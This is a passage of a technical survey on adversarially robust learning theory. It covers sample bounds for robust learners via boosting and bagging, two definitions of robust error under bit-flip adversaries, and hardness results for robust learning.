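For every choice of weights, Step 3 needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. If we draw alterations at random according to the weights, the theory of ordinary learning shows that a number proportional to d is enough for some draw to guarantee that every classifier in H that fits it has weighted error below 1/3. An RERM trained on the examples those alterations come from labels all the examples' alterations correctly. It therefore fits the draw, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

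The final vote depends on only about k = d·d* training examples, since each of its d* classifiers is trained on about d of them. For a fixed choice of these k examples, the other m − k are independent tests, and a classifier with robust error above ε passes them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m − k). There are at most m^k choices, so if m is somewhat larger than k/ε, it is unlikely that any of them produces a bad classifier that passes. Robust learning therefore needs at most about d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, d·d* can be as large as 20,470, while the corresponding factor in ordinary learning is d, or 10.

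### Bagging

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed the factor d* from the sample bound. Its learner uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains many classifiers on random resamples of the same data and takes a majority vote. In Montasser's version, each round picks a number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. In the realizable setting, (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to a constant factor.

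The proof starts with a rule φ that picks one alteration φ(x) from U(x) for each input x, without looking at the training sample. Predicting the labels of the points φ(x) is an ordinary learning problem of VC dimension at most d, and an RERM makes no errors on its training examples in this problem, so known bounds for ordinary learning apply. Let p(x) be the fraction of RERMs, over random training samples of size m, that mislabel φ(x). The average of p(x)² over inputs is at most a constant times d/m. Since this holds for every φ, it also holds when φ picks the alteration that the most RERMs mislabel. The probability that a random input has an alteration that at least half of the RERMs mislabel is therefore at most a constant times d/m.

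An adversary who faces a single RERM can choose an alteration that exploits that classifier's errors, and in the class of VC dimension 1 this succeeds on a constant fraction of inputs. Against the vote, the adversary needs one alteration that makes half of the RERMs err at once. This argument uses many independent samples, but resamples of one training set can replace them, because each resample leaves out any given example with probability at least about 37%.

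### A counting proof of the optimal rate

Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same rate independently in September 2026, with a different form of bagging and an elementary proof. Their learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on those it keeps. In the exact version, the learner runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets A of the training set and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers h_A.

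To bound the error of this vote, take a sample of m examples that some classifier in H labels without robust errors. Leave out example i and take the vote over the 2^(m−1) subsets that don't contain it. If this vote has a robust error on example i, call it a leave-one-out mistake. Let q be the number of examples for which this happens. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60d as follows:

1. For each mistake i, fix a witness, meaning an alteration z_i in U(x_i) that the vote mislabels. At least half of the 2^(m−1) subsets without i then produce an RERM that errs at z_i, which is at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets.
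2. A random subset's RERM therefore errs at q/4 or more of the q witnesses on average. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce an RERM that errs at q/5 or more. If the fraction of such subsets were g < 1/16, the average would be less than gq + (1 − g)q/5, which is less than q/4.
3. An RERM never errs at the witness of an example it was trained on, because it labels every alteration of its training inputs correctly. If h_A errs at a particular set of r witnesses, A must omit all r of the corresponding examples. Only a fraction 2^(−r) of subsets do so.
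4. By Sauer's lemma, classifiers from a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q witnesses, if q ≥ d ≥ 1. Here e is about 2.718.
5. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore occur for at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets. By step 3, it occurs for at most a fraction 2^(−q/5). Together, these bounds give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side of the last inequality grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only like q^d. At q = 60d, the left side is 4096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is already smaller. So q cannot exceed 60d. If d = 0, the class has only one classifier and there are no mistakes.

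This proof uses the perturbation map U only to choose one witness from each set U(x), so it works whether U(x) has two members or infinitely many.

The count gives an error rate when one new example is added to a training set of m. Each of the m + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the vote trained on the others has a robust error on the new one with probability at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10, 12,000 examples guarantee an average robust error of at most 5%. To guarantee a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, and not only on average, the learner trains such a vote on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and predicts with the majority of these votes. This takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor.

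No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all perturbation maps, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x. In this worst-case sense, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a modest sample can be enough to identify a robust classifier, so a shortage of data cannot by itself explain adversarial examples in general.

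### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, an RERM may make robust errors on its own training examples, so step 3 of the counting proof fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the examples a random subset keeps with those it omits. On the kept examples, the RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample. On the omitted examples, it may make more, but at fixed witnesses the expected difference is at most about √(dm), by a standard bound for classes of VC dimension d.

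A majority vote is too crude here, because it ignores how close the vote was. The learner therefore records the fraction of RERMs that output 1, averages it over initial parts of the sample, and uses a held-out third of the sample to choose the best threshold for this fraction. If R* is the lowest robust error in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust error of the result is at most

R* + C [ √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ]

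for some constant C. It follows that (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough up to a constant, as in ordinary agnostic learning, and that fewer are enough if R* is small. Montasser's agnostic learner combines bagging with boosting, and its bound has an additional factor of log² m.

### Proper learners that succeed

Whether proper learning fails depends on the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper robust learner exists if the class has a finite projection number. The projection number is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in H, some classifier in H agrees with the majority vote at every point where fewer than 1/k of the collection's classifiers are in the minority. The learner can then output that classifier instead of the majority vote. The learner's sample complexity is (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant.

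The class of VC dimension 1 described above has no finite projection number. Of all the classifiers built for one large m, at most one outputs −1 at any given alteration, so a classifier that followed the majority would have to output +1 at every alteration. No classifier in the class does this and also labels the original inputs correctly.

### Finite perturbation sets and tolerance

Before 2026, researchers had avoided the factor d* by restricting the problem. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved that if no set U(x) has more than k members, a single RERM call succeeds with about (d log k)/ε examples. Sets of altered images are finite, but log k can be large. If the adversary may raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 brightness levels, there are 17^3072 possible changes, and log₂ k is about 12,600. For proper learners, a factor of log k is sometimes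 unavoidable. Bagging removes it from the sample bound by making more RERM calls and giving up properness.

The number of alterations, k, also matters if the learner can call only a non-robust learning algorithm. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed how to build a robust learner from such an algorithm with a number of calls that grows like log k, and proved that this growth is unavoidable.

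In tolerant learning, the adversary can move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier in H would against an adversary with the larger radius (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced this model in 2023. The best sample bound before bagging was roughly d(log d + n log(1 + 1/γ))/ε, where n is the number of input coordinates. For n = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the second term in the brackets is about 7,400. Montasser's theorem removes both terms and doesn't need the tolerance.

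Even with tolerance, proper learning is impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1. But under additional geometric conditions, a tolerant version of RERM works for bounded perturbation sets.

### How many calls to RERM

A vote over all 2^m subsets is impossible to compute for realistic m, so both bagging learners sample the voters. The sampled vote must agree with the full vote at every point the adversary might choose, except where the full vote is close. A random sample of about d* classifiers achieves this, because uniform convergence also holds when inputs and classifiers swap roles.

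| Learner | Examples, realizable setting | RERM calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single RERM | Can fail for any number | 1 |
| Boosting (2019) | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | About m^d |
| Montasser's bagging | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | About d* + log(1/δ) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, sampled subsets | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | About d* + log(m/δ) for each initial part of the sample |

Bagging's RERM calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous ones. If one RERM call is efficient and d* is polynomial in d, the whole learner is efficient. But efficient RERM is a strong requirement, which even halfspaces meet only for some perturbation maps.

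In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three error-minimising classifiers reaches the optimal rate. Montasser proved that nothing similar holds for robust learning. For every d and every sample size m, there is a collection of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 with the following property. Any learner limited to d* − 1 calls (2,046 when d = 10) has robust error above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, for some class in the collection and some realizable distribution.

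Each class in this proof consists of many classifiers f_1, …, f_K. Every point that the adversary can choose has a hidden type (b, J), where b is +1 or −1 and J is a set of at most 2^d − 1 indices. The classifier f_i outputs −b at this point if i is in J, and b otherwise. One classifier, the target, has no robust errors on the data. For each example, the classifiers with a robust error form a random set that never includes the target but includes most of the other classifiers.

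K is so large that many classifiers remain consistent with the m training examples, and the target is unlikely to be among the few that the RERM calls return. Suppose the learner has received d* − 1 = 2(2^d − 1) classifiers. Split their indices into two sets Q and Q′ of 2^d − 1 each, and take one point of type (+1, Q) and one of type (−1, Q′). Classifiers in Q output −1 at both points, and classifiers in Q′ output +1 at both. The target outputs +1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so the learner cannot tell from the returned classifiers which point is which. Assigning types to points at random also hides this information in other ways. On new examples where the adversary can use these points, the learner can do little better than guess. With one more classifier, one of the two sets would be too large to be part of a type, and the argument would fail.

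This limit applies to learners that know the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns. A learner that could inspect the class directly would know the types without guessing. The bound also concerns specially built classes. For halfspaces, d* is about d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units, it is at most polynomial in d.

### Why one task can need more data to be robust

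In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a particular distribution, robust learning can require more examples than standard learning. In their main example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise in each of its n coordinates. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √n. The noise has standard deviation σ = c n^(1/4), for a small constant c.

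A single example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning, with w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, θ contributes a term of size |θ|² = n to the score, and the largest noise term, the inner product of the noise in the two examples, is about σ²√n = c²n. If c is small, the classifier is right at least 99% of the time.

Now suppose an adversary can change every coordinate by up to ρ. As with any linear classifier, this can move the score by up to ρ times the sum of the |w_i|. Each w_i consists mostly of noise of size σ, so the sum is about n^(5/4) up to a constant, and the adversary wins if ρ is much larger than n^(−1/4). Averaging yx over m examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√m. The adversary then fails if ρσ/√m is below a constant, which takes about ρ²σ² examples, or ρ²√n up to a constant. This works for ρ up to 1/4.

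No other method does much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues let θ be a random Gaussian vector. Given the training examples, the learner's best prediction is that new inputs with label +1 follow a Gaussian distribution around some centre v, and those with label −1 follow the same distribution around −v. If no coordinate of v is larger than ρ, the adversary can subtract v from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat guessing. The coordinates of v are this small unless the learner has at least about ρ²√n/log n examples. The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, since v depends only on the training data.

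This lower bound is compatible with the optimal rates of 2026, which concern the hardest distribution. Halfspaces in n dimensions have d = n + 1, so the worst-case number of examples is proportional to n, with or without an adversary. On the Gaussian task, an ordinary learner needs only one example, and a robust learner needs about √n for constant ρ. With n = 10,000, these numbers are 1 and about 100, up to constants, while the worst-case bound is at least 10,000. Requiring robustness can therefore remove much of the advantage of an easy distribution, but it cannot raise the number of examples needed above the worst-case rate.

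The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a similar task in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches a pattern for its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers still need about √n for robustness, up to logarithmic factors. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

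### Overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks often do much better on their training data than on new data. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of its test errors under attack were on images it otherwise got right. For handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did.

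Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that overfitting during adversarial training greatly harms robustness on several image datasets, including ImageNet. Training an ordinary network for as long as possible usually does little harm, but in adversarial training the robust error on new images can rise while the robust loss on the training set is still falling. Stopping training earlier was enough to match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

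There are at least two possible explanations. Real images may resemble the Gaussian task, in which case the training sets are too small for any method, and only more data or prior knowledge would help. Or the data may contain enough information, but a single network trained to fit it may be the wrong kind of output, as in the class of VC dimension 1. A vote of several adversarially trained networks could then help considerably. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether methods like theirs reduce overfitting in practice. The theorems don't settle which explanation is right, and in 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether natural classes of neural networks have a gap between proper and improper learning. We also can't learn much about large networks from the optimal rates, because these networks can fit arbitrary labels on their training images. Such a network class shatters the training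 set, so d is at least m and a bound like 60d/(m + 1) is useless.

If more data can improve robustness, some of it may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into a part that measures accuracy on unaltered inputs and a part that measures how often an alteration changes the prediction. The second part doesn't involve the correct label, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled inputs. Training this way improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

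Adversarially trained models tend to make more errors on unaltered inputs than standard models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can widen this gap for Gaussian and binary data like those of Schmidt and colleagues, and determined when the gap starts to shrink.

### A fixed class and perturbation map

The rate (d + log(1/δ))/ε is optimal if the learner must handle every perturbation map. For a particular class H and map U, far fewer examples may be enough. In an extreme case, H contains all classifiers and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Only a constant classifier can be robust, so a single example is enough to determine which label to output, even though d is infinite. A less artificial case is halfspaces over infinitely many features, where the adversary can change all but k of them. The learner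 can ignore the features the adversary controls, so about k examples are enough for any fixed accuracy.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) describes a learner that is nearly optimal for each pair of H and U. The learner uses a graph whose nodes are the data sets of size m that some classifier in H labels without robust errors. An edge joins two data sets that differ in one example if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and share an allowed alteration z. A learner that sees the other m − 1 examples and must label z cannot be right for both data sets, so predicting a label amounts to choosing a direction for the edge. The best choice of directions gives a learner that, with 2m − 1 examples, has at most four times the lowest worst-case average error possible with m examples. A number derived from this graph is finite exactly when robust learning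 is possible, and it determines the sample complexity up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's 2026 theorem implies that this number is at most a constant times d.

The learner for the graph uses the whole map U. Adversarial training uses U only at the training inputs, which can be a serious handicap. Montasser and colleagues give an example with triples of points: a positive input, a negative input and a point between them. For each triple, a coin toss decides which of the two inputs the adversary can move to the middle point. All classifiers in H label the two inputs correctly, but H contains every possible labelling of the middle points. Anyone who knows U can label each middle point correctly without any training data. A learner that knows U only at its training inputs must guess for all the other triples, and for every sample size there is a distribution on which its average robust error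 is at least 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the example doesn't contradict the success of bagging, which also uses U only at the training inputs.

The graph is often infinite, and its definition gives no direct way to calculate how many examples are needed for, say, a given network architecture and radius. In 2022 Montasser and colleagues also conjectured that a new combinatorial dimension gives the optimal sample complexity for each pair of H and U. Hanneke and Shaeiri list this conjecture among the problems their work leaves open.

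## What changes when a perturbation can alter the true label

The sample bounds for VC classes assume that an altered input keeps the label of the original. This is reasonable for photographs of boats and dogs, because no small change turns one into the other. But a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a classifier that still labels it a 3 is wrong.

### Two definitions of robust error

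Let the inputs be strings of n bits, of which the adversary can flip at most ρ, and let c be the function that gives every input its true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two ways to define a robust error of a classifier h at an input x:

- Constant in the ball: some z within ρ flips of x has h(z) ≠ c(x).
- Exact in the ball: some z within ρ flips of x has h(z) ≠ c(z).

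In both cases, the robust error of h is the probability that a random x has such a z.

For example, suppose that inputs have three bits, the true label is the first bit, the data consist of 000 and 111 with equal probability, and the adversary can flip one bit. Two simple classifiers then get opposite results:

| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball error | Exact-in-the-ball error |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 |
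| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 |

The first-bit classifier is always correct, but flipping the first bit changes its output, which is an error under the constant definition. Flipping one bit of 000 or 111 never changes the majority, but the majority classifier is wrong on 100, where it outputs 0 and the true label is 1.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a more lenient definition, which counts a perturbation only if it preserves the true label and h misclassifies the result. Under this definition, both classifiers have no robust error.

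Under the constant definition, the true function can have a higher robust error than a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1, and inputs are uniformly random. An adversary who can flip one bit can change the true function's output whenever at least two of the three bits are 1, so the true function has a robust error of 1/2. The classifier that always outputs 0 has a robust error of only 1/8.

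Under the exact definition, the true function never has a robust error. But a learner cannot compute a classifier's robust error, even on the training set, because this requires the true labels of inputs that are not in the set.

### No guarantee for all distributions

Gourdeau and colleagues study learning under the exact definition. They require the number of examples to be polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target function c, but allow unlimited computation and improper learners. Even so, if the adversary can flip a single bit, only trivial classes are learnable for every distribution. A class is trivial if it has only one function, or two that differ on every input.

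The proof is simplest for two functions, c1(x) = x1 and c2(x) = x2, and a distribution on which the first two bits are always equal. Both functions give every training example the same label, so a learner cannot tell which is the target, however much data it has. But flipping the first bit makes them disagree. Whatever h outputs at the altered input, it is wrong for one of the two targets, so its robust errors for the two targets add up to at least 1. If a coin toss chooses the target, the expected robust error is at least 1/2. Ordinary learning is easy here, since either function has zero ordinary error.

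Any non-trivial class contains two functions that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, some flip must take us from an input where the functions agree to one where they disagree. When the distribution is concentrated on the input just before that flip, the learner cannot tell the two functions apart, but the adversary can reach the disagreement by flipping one bit.

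These distributions are artificial. Gourdeau concedes in the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) that if one feature always duplicates another, an input on which they differ may be meaningless, and expecting a learner to handle it may be unfair. The later results therefore restrict the distribution.

### Two conjunctions that a sample cannot distinguish

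A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the variables on some list are 1, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary learning of a monotone conjunction takes a number of examples roughly proportional to n, the number of variables. Robust learning under the exact definition can require far more when the examples come from the uniform distribution.

Take two conjunctions c1 and c2 with 2ρ variables each and none in common.

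1. A random input satisfies a given one of them with probability 2^(−2ρ). With up to about 0.35 × 2^(2ρ) examples, there is at least an even chance that both conjunctions label the whole sample 0. The learner then has no information about which is the target.
2. At least half of all inputs already have ρ or more of c2's variables equal to 1. The adversary can set the rest to 1 with at most ρ flips, which makes c2 output 1. These flips don't affect c1, which almost always still outputs 0.
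3. The two conjunctions therefore disagree within the adversary's reach on nearly half of all inputs or more. As before, any h must be wrong for one of them at each such disagreement. For a randomly chosen target, the expected robust error is more than 5/48, or about 10%.

With ρ = 10, even 360,000 examples may all have the label 0. The classifier that always outputs 0 would then label them all correctly, and its ordinary error is only about one in a million. But its exact robust error is 59%, because the adversary succeeds whenever at least 10 of the target's 20 variables are already 1.

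If ρ grows faster than log n, 2^(2ρ) grows faster than any polynomial in n, so efficient robust learning is impossible. The same is true for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as halfspaces. The 2021 paper proved this, and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) made the exponential dependence on ρ explicit. An earlier bound by Diochnos and colleagues covers more classes but is informative only if ρ is at least about √n. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, while log₂ n is about 13.

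### Learning against log n flips

The standard learner for monotone conjunctions succeeds if ρ is O(log n). It starts with the conjunction of all n variables and removes every variable that is 0 in some example labeled 1. It never removes a variable of the target c, so its output h is 0 wherever c is 0. For the uniform distribution and ρ = log₂ n, the proof has two cases, depending on the number l of variables in c.

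If l is small, examples with the label 1 are common enough to identify the target exactly. A random example has the label 1 and a 0 for a given irrelevant variable with probability 2^(−l−1), so 2^(l+1) ln(n/δ) examples are enough to remove all irrelevant variables with probability at least 1 − δ. The learned hypothesis is then the target itself, so it makes no errors however many bits are flipped.

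A random input typically has about l/2 of the target's l variables equal to 1. If l is at least 4ρ, the adversary can flip at most l/4 bits, so it can make the conjunction true only if at least 3l/4 of those variables are already 1. This has probability at most e^(−l/8). On all other inputs, c is 0 everywhere within the adversary's reach, and so is h. The robust error is therefore at most ε if l is also at least 8 ln(1/ε).

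The first case only has to cover values of l up to the larger of 4 log₂ n and 8 ln(1/ε), so the number of examples is polynomial. For fixed ε and large n, about 2n⁴ ln(n/δ) examples suffice, while the lower bound for the same ρ is about 0.35n². With 1,000 bits and ten flips, the two bounds are roughly 2 × 10^13 and 350,000 examples, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between them.

The result extends to log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor α. These distributions allow some dependence between bits but exclude duplicated bits. The limit of log n flips comes from restricting the learner to polynomially many examples. A learner allowed a larger number of examples, r(n), could withstand a number of flips proportional to log r(n).

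### Decision lists and other classes

A k-decision list checks a sequence of conditions, each a conjunction of at most k variables or negated variables, and outputs the label attached to the first condition that holds. The 2021 paper proved that 1-decision lists, 2-decision lists and monotone k-decision lists are learnable against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. The 2022 paper extended this to all k-decision lists for fixed k.

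Both papers use an ordinary learner but aim for a much smaller ordinary error. The inputs on which it disagrees with the target form a union of sets, each defined by a formula that is an "and" of clauses with at most k literals. The main step shows that if such a formula is true with very small probability, an adversary with log n flips can rarely make it true. If the formula has many clauses that share no variables with each other, a random input usually violates too many of them for the adversary to repair. Otherwise, the proof selects as many such clauses as possible. Every clause in the formula then shares a variable with a selected clause, so fixing the selected clauses' variables shortens all remaining clauses to at most k − 1 literals, and the argument can be repeated.

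The bound is polynomial for each k, but its degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k (1 + α)^(2k²). For k = 2 and the uniform distribution, this expression equals 16,384, so the theorem proves learnability only in principle.

Gourdeau's thesis collects the numbers of flips that efficient learners can withstand under the exact definition:

| Class | Distribution | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | Arbitrary | 0 |
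| Monotone conjunctions | Log-Lipschitz | Order log n |
| k-decision lists, fixed k | Log-Lipschitz | Order log n |
| Parities | Log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majorities | Uniform | n |
| Halfspaces | Log-Lipschitz | At most order log n; attainability open in 2023 |

A correctly learned parity has robust error 1 under the constant-in-the-ball definition and 0 under the exact definition. A parity outputs whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes its output, and its constant-in-the-ball error is 1. Two different parities disagree on a uniformly random input with probability at least 1/2, so a proper learner with ordinary error below 1/2 has found the target exactly and has no robust error under the exact definition.

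All the classes that Gourdeau and colleagues studied withstand log n flips under the uniform distribution. The 2022 paper left open whether every efficiently learnable class does.

### Asking for labels near the training points

A learner that can ask for the label of any input can identify a monotone conjunction with n queries. It starts from the all-ones input, sets one bit at a time to 0, and checks whether the label changes. In practice, people may be unable to label such artificial inputs. Baum and Lang found in 1992 that handwritten characters generated as queries often looked meaningless to human labellers.

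Local label queries, which Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade introduced in 2013, are restricted to inputs near a training point. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues proved in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) that these queries don't raise the log n limit for conjunctions that may include negated variables. Under the uniform distribution, 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) local label queries are not enough for robust learning.

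The proof again uses two disjoint sets of 2ρ variables. Each variable may appear plain or negated, so there are 2^(4ρ) possible pairs of conjunctions. An input labeled 0 rules out at most one conjunction on each set, and therefore at most 2^(2ρ+1) pairs. With ρ = 10, all 1,024 examples and 512 queries together eliminate at most 0.3% of the pairs. The distance at which the learner may ask for labels doesn't matter. The argument fails for monotone conjunctions because each set of variables then allows only one conjunction. Gourdeau and colleagues left that case open.

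A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier h and a training point x, and learns whether h equals c everywhere within λ flips of x. If not, it receives an input where they differ.

These queries are not enough for arbitrary distributions if λ < ρ. Suppose all training inputs are 00…0, and the target is the conjunction of either the first ρ or the first ρ + 1 variables. Both conjunctions are 0 everywhere within λ flips of 00…0, so no query distinguishes them, but they differ at an input that the adversary can reach with ρ flips.

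If λ = ρ, conjunctions become learnable for every distribution and every ρ. The learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals (the n variables and their negations). Its conjunction always includes every literal in the target, so each counterexample has the true label 1 and removes at least one unnecessary literal. These removals never create a disagreement around a training point that has already passed its query. The learner needs at most one query per training point plus 2n more. With n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 2,260 examples and 2,460 queries are enough.

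Other classes cost more. Up to constant factors, Gourdeau and colleagues obtained these bounds, where m is the number of examples:

| Class | m | Local equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | (n + log(1/δ))/ε | m + 2n |
| Halfspaces on bits, integer weights with total size at most W | (n + min(n, W) log(W + n) + log(1/δ))/ε | m W² log n |
| Halfspaces on real inputs, Euclidean adversary with precision τ | (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε | m B²/τ² |

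In the last row, B limits the length of the altered inputs. The precision restriction requires h and c to disagree on a whole ball of radius τ around any counterexample. Without this restriction, counterexamples could lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and no finite number of queries would always be enough.

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating such queries with an adversary that searches for errors, as in adversarial training. Under the constant definition, this search needs only h and the label of x, so the obstacle is computation. The exact definition also requires the true labels of the altered inputs.

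### Why the bounds for VC classes still hold

The optimal rate of Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri holds for every distribution and grows only linearly with the VC dimension, which is n for monotone conjunctions. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound because the positive results use the constant definition, under which a training example (x, y) gives the correct label for every allowed alteration of x. Under the exact definition, which the lower bound uses, the example gives only the label of x itself.

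The cases that are hard under the exact-in-the-ball definition are either easy or excluded under the constant-in-the-ball definition. When the target is a conjunction of 20 variables and ρ = 10, a classifier that always answers 0 has a constant-in-the-ball error of about one in a million, compared with an exact-in-the-ball error of 59%. In the example with two equal bits, c1 and c2 both have a constant-in-the-ball error of 1, so neither satisfies the realizability assumption.

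If no allowed alteration changes the true label, the two definitions coincide and the VC bounds apply to both. The lower-bound proofs cannot work in that case, because they need two possible targets that agree at x and disagree at some alteration z, which means at least one of them must change its label between x and z. The computational hardness result in the 2021 paper, by contrast, holds under both definitions.

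## Tasks that are easy to learn but intractable to learn robustly

The hardness proof by Gourdeau and colleagues is the shortest of several published since 2018. In all of these proofs, one feature of the input reveals the label, so ordinary learning is easy, but the adversary can overwrite that feature. The rest of the input also determines the label and survives the attack, but no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the label from it.

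### A reduction from any hard learning problem

Suppose a class of functions c on n bits is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. To build the robust task, we encode each input x by repeating every bit 2k + 1 times and appending the label c(x). For k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. The adversary may flip any k bits.

The last bit always equals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. A robust classifier also exists. It recovers x despite k flips by taking a majority vote in each block, then computes c(x). Since k flips never change the true label, the constant and exact definitions give the same robust error on this task.

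An efficient robust learner would solve the original problem in three steps:

1. Encode each training example (x, c(x)) as above, which is possible because the training data include the label.
2. Run the robust learner on the encoded examples to get a classifier h.
3. To label a new input x, encode it with 0 as the last bit and apply h.

If the true label is 1, the last bit in step 3 is wrong. But an adversary could have flipped that bit, so h must still be right on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

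The blocks protect against k flips among (2k + 1)n + 1 bits, which is only about 1/(2n) of the bits. An error-correcting code that adds redundancy more efficiently can protect against flips in a constant fraction of the bits.

The reduction needs a problem that is hard on average, and pseudorandom functions provide one if one-way functions exist. A pseudorandom function F_K depends on a secret key K, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin tosses without the key. So an efficient learner can't predict F_K at a new input, even after asking for its values at other inputs of its choice. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that label queries therefore don't make the robust task feasible either.

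Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that, for classes of efficiently computable functions, standard kinds of reduction can't derive such hardness from P ≠ NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, avoided this barrier by limiting the number of examples. They constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that a slow learner can learn from a constant number of examples, while a fast learner can learn it from about n. With only about log n examples, no polynomial-time learner succeeds unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The reduction above preserves the number of examples, so it turns this class into a task where efficient robust learning needs more data than slow robust learning. A sharper version of the tradeoff assumed a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis,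 and the 2026 refutation removes that support.

### Gaussian data with a secret subspace

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck and colleagues proved hardness without any assumption, but only for statistical query (SQ) algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a function h of the input, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the average of h over each class, with an error of at most τ, instead of individual examples. Most known learning methods fit this description, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries.

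The construction starts with two distributions on the line that have the same low moments but never take nearly the same value. The l-th moment of a distribution is the average of x^l. The smallest case looks like this:

| Distribution | Values | Average of x² | Average of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 with probability 2/3, √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each | 1 | 3 |
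| Standard Gaussian | All real numbers | 1 | 3 |

All odd moments are 0, so A and B match the Gaussian in the first three moments, yet every value of A is at least √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 from every value of B. In general, A takes t values and B takes t + 1, which are the zeros of two consecutive Hermite polynomials. Both match at least the first t moments of the Gaussian, and A's values stay about 1/√t from B's, up to a constant factor. Bubeck and colleagues then blur the values with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/t, which is much smaller than the gap, and shrink the values slightly to preserve the moments.

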